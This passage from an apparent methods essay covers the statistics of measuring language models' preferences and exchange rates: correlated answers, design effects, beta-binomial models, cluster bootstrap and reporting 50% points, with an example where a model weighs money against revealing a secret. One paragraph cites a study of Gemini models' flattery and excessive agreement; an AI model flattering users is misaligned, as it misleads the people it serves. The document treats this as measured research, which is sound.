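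The critic who reran the Utility Engineering code asked GPT-4o mini to choose between a sum of money and a human life. The same prompt sometimes produced a split of about 60/40 in favor of the money and sometimes about 90/10 in favor of saving the life. Calls made close together tended to give the same split. The token probabilities changed along with the sampled answers, so reading them directly would not have solved the problem. The study's first author had not seen this behavior and reported nearly identical exchange rates across runs.

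Suppose the two splits are equally common, and the researcher collects 100 answers in one short session. The answers will show a rate of about 60% or about 10% for the money, with a standard error of at most five points, when the long-run average is 35%. Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 when answers in the same group are no more alike than other answers and 1 when they are identical. The design effect,

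DE = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

gives the factor by which grouping inflates the variance when each group has m answers. Here ρ is 0.27 and m is 100, so DE is about 28, and the 100 answers are worth three or four independent ones.

Responses to the same wording also form a group. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Gemini models, used 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation within prompts was only 0.171, but the design effect was 5.15, so the responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

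Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found a much stronger effect. Seven open-weight models judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of the benchmark, the correlation ρ between repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across models, so ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More repeats would hardly have helped, because the equivalent number of independent judgments can't exceed 1/ρ.

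Whether this matters depends on what the researcher wants to generalize to. Repeated answers to one fixed wording can be independent draws from that wording's choice probability, provided the model doesn't drift between sessions. For claims about how the model treats confidences in general, the number of wordings limits the precision. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work by Abadie and colleagues to make a similar point, that whether to treat data as clustered depends on how the researcher sampled them, and that correlation within groups is not enough to decide it.

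The experiment's layout affects which results are unreliable. If every wording appears at every loss, a wording that favors revealing the secret raises all the rates together. The fit tests may then be roughly right, but the standard interval understates the uncertainty in the 50% point for wordings in general. If each loss has its own wordings or its own session, the rates vary separately, and a correct curve can appear to fit badly.

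For example, if the 100 answers at each of the five losses came from ten separate sessions of ten answers, with ρ = 0.2, the design effect would be 2.8. A correct curve would then fail the deviance test about 43% of the time instead of 5%. Dividing each deviance by 2.8 roughly corrects for this. The log-log curve now passes, with its deviance reduced from 9.8 to 3.5, but the linear curve still fails at 15.7. The 95% interval for the log-axis logistic curve's 50% point widens from $269–$390 to $237–$443.

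### Two remedies for dependence

Toxicologists encounter this problem in studies of litters because pups from the same mother tend to respond alike. The statistician Dennis Boos adapted the standard tests for probit and logistic curves to such data, using an experiment on birth defects in mice exposed to dioxins. In psychology, the problem arises because a person's attention drifts over a session. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016) point out in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* that a goodness-of-fit test can detect the extra variation but does not give correct intervals when it is present.

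Their remedy is the beta-binomial model. Each group of answers at a stake gets its own choice probability, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean is the curve's value P(x). Given that probability, the answers in the group are independent. The model adds one parameter, ρ, and reduces to the ordinary model when ρ is zero. For the model judges, Zhang and Martinez found that standard 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the true value in all 42 settings. On the balanced part of the benchmark, the beta-binomial model raised the share of intervals containing the true value to 90%.

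Fitting the model requires data that record which session or wording each answer came from. With only one total per stake, the software has to estimate ρ from how far the totals lie from the curve, so a badly chosen curve looks like a good one with noisy answers. In the five-loss example, the linear logistic curve might seem to fit well enough for this reason, with wide intervals around the wrong price.

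The whole-wording bootstrap makes fewer assumptions. The researcher draws wordings at random with replacement, keeps each drawn wording's answers at every stake, refits the curve, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting 50% points. The *evalci* library also resamples whole groups. Kireyev found a roughly 16-fold spread in what models would pay for a better-reviewed hotel, and a cluster bootstrap gave an interval of 11.7-fold to 23.7-fold for that spread.

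Resampling wordings works poorly when there are few of them. Five wordings allow only 126 different resamples, and none of these includes a sixth wording that might behave differently. For a related method, *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests at the 5% level give false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. Fifty wordings with ten answers each are therefore a better use of 500 answers than five wordings with 100 each.

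*Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* reports simulations in which a person's threshold varied from trial to trial, with only a slight effect on the intervals. This is some evidence that dependence is less serious than the above suggests. But if the threshold changes independently on every trial, the answers stay independent and the average curve only becomes flatter. The result therefore gives little reassurance when a model gives one split all morning and another all afternoon.

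### Accuracy on held-out choices

Studies that estimate utilities from paired choices often report how well the utilities predict choices left out of the fitting. High accuracy shows that the choices follow a consistent order. It is weak evidence about the shape of a curve, because a prediction counts as correct whenever it gives the chosen option a probability above 50%.

The share of answers predicted correctly barely distinguishes the five fitted curves. Four of them predict that the model will usually keep the secret at $32, $100 and $316 and usually reveal it at $1,000 and $3,162. If new answers had the same rates as before, each of these four would predict 81% of them correctly, including the linear logistic curve, which the deviance test overwhelmingly rejected. The log-log curve would predict 80% correctly. To compare shapes on held-out answers, a researcher should therefore use the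 deviance or another score that depends on the predicted probabilities.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, checked how well fitted utilities predicted held-out choices before testing whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer, and found that they do not. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals, and enacting policies. They fitted a separate Thurstonian model to each of the 28 combinations of model and area, holding out 5% of the pairs. The utilities predicted between 88.9% and 100% of the held-out choices, with an average of 94.4%, and every combination passed the 85% threshold.

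They also checked whether utility always rose with the number of people saved from the same group. The rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility averaged 0.9998 over the 21 combinations that involved numbers, and the lowest was 0.9979. This is strong evidence against the kind of misordering the critic found when rerunning the earlier study, at least for lives and these models.

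A rank correlation can't show which axis to use, though, because it stays at 1 whether utility rises with the number of lives, with its logarithm, or in sudden jumps. Zhou and Ackerman also collected the choices at temperature zero, so there was little random variation to show how gradually the models switch. Their checks support the order of the outcomes, which was enough for their experiment. Estimating an exchange rate would also require comparing the utility at each amount with the fitted log or linear curve.

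### Dropping poor fits

Dropping goods whose curves fit badly favors those that happen to suit a log curve, and it can also favor goods with shallow slopes. Mazeika and colleagues set a limit of 0.05 on the mean squared error in utility. Suppose the utilities of two goods depart from a log curve in the same way, relative to their slopes. If one good has a slope of 0.5 and a mean squared error of 0.10, the rule drops it. If the other has a slope of 0.2, its error is 0.10 × (0.2/0.5)² = 0.016, so the rule keeps it.

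The rule therefore tends to keep the goods whose shallow slopes exaggerate exchange rates. I don't know how much this affected the published rates. The size of the effect would depend on the slopes of the dropped goods.

Dividing each error by the spread of that good's utilities would remove this bias, but a claim that log curves fit well should cover all the goods tested. The researcher can still report a dropped good's utility at each amount and any amounts between which it overtakes another good.

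### What to report when several curves pass

Three curves passed in the five-loss example, and the researcher has no good reason to publish the 50% point from only one of them. Averaging the three points would hide their disagreement. It is more informative to list the 50% point and deviance for each combination of link and axis, including those whose curves failed.

The report should also include an estimate made without fitting a curve. The observed rate is 47% at $316 and 80% at $1,000, so 50% is one eleventh of the way from the lower rate to the higher one. A straight line between the two points puts the 50% point at $351 on a log axis and $378 on a linear one. These estimates differ by only 8%, compared with 74% when the only stakes were $100 and $1,000.

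If an observed rate falls as the stakes rise, isotonic regression can remove the dip before interpolation. It averages neighboring rates that are out of order, which gives the closest set of rates that never falls. With equal numbers of answers, rates of 46% and 42% at successive stakes would both become 44%. This suits small dips due to sampling noise, but if a large dip persists in new answers, it would hide a real reversal.

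Interpolation also has sampling error. With 100 answers, a rate of 47% is compatible with a true rate from 37% to 57%, so the true crossing could lie below $316. Only the rates at $100 and $1,000 are clearly on opposite sides of 50%. Collecting another 100 answers at each of $250 and $450 would improve the estimate more than any refinement of the link function.

For the confidence dilemma, the result could read: "At a loss of about $350, estimated by interpolation, the model reveals the secret as often as it keeps it. The three curves that passed give $322 to $398. A linear logistic curve gives $588 but fits poorly. We tested losses from $32 to $3,162, with 100 answers per loss, at temperature 1." The researcher should add the number of wordings, sessions and refusals, and the observed rate at every loss, so that someone who prefers another curve can fit it.
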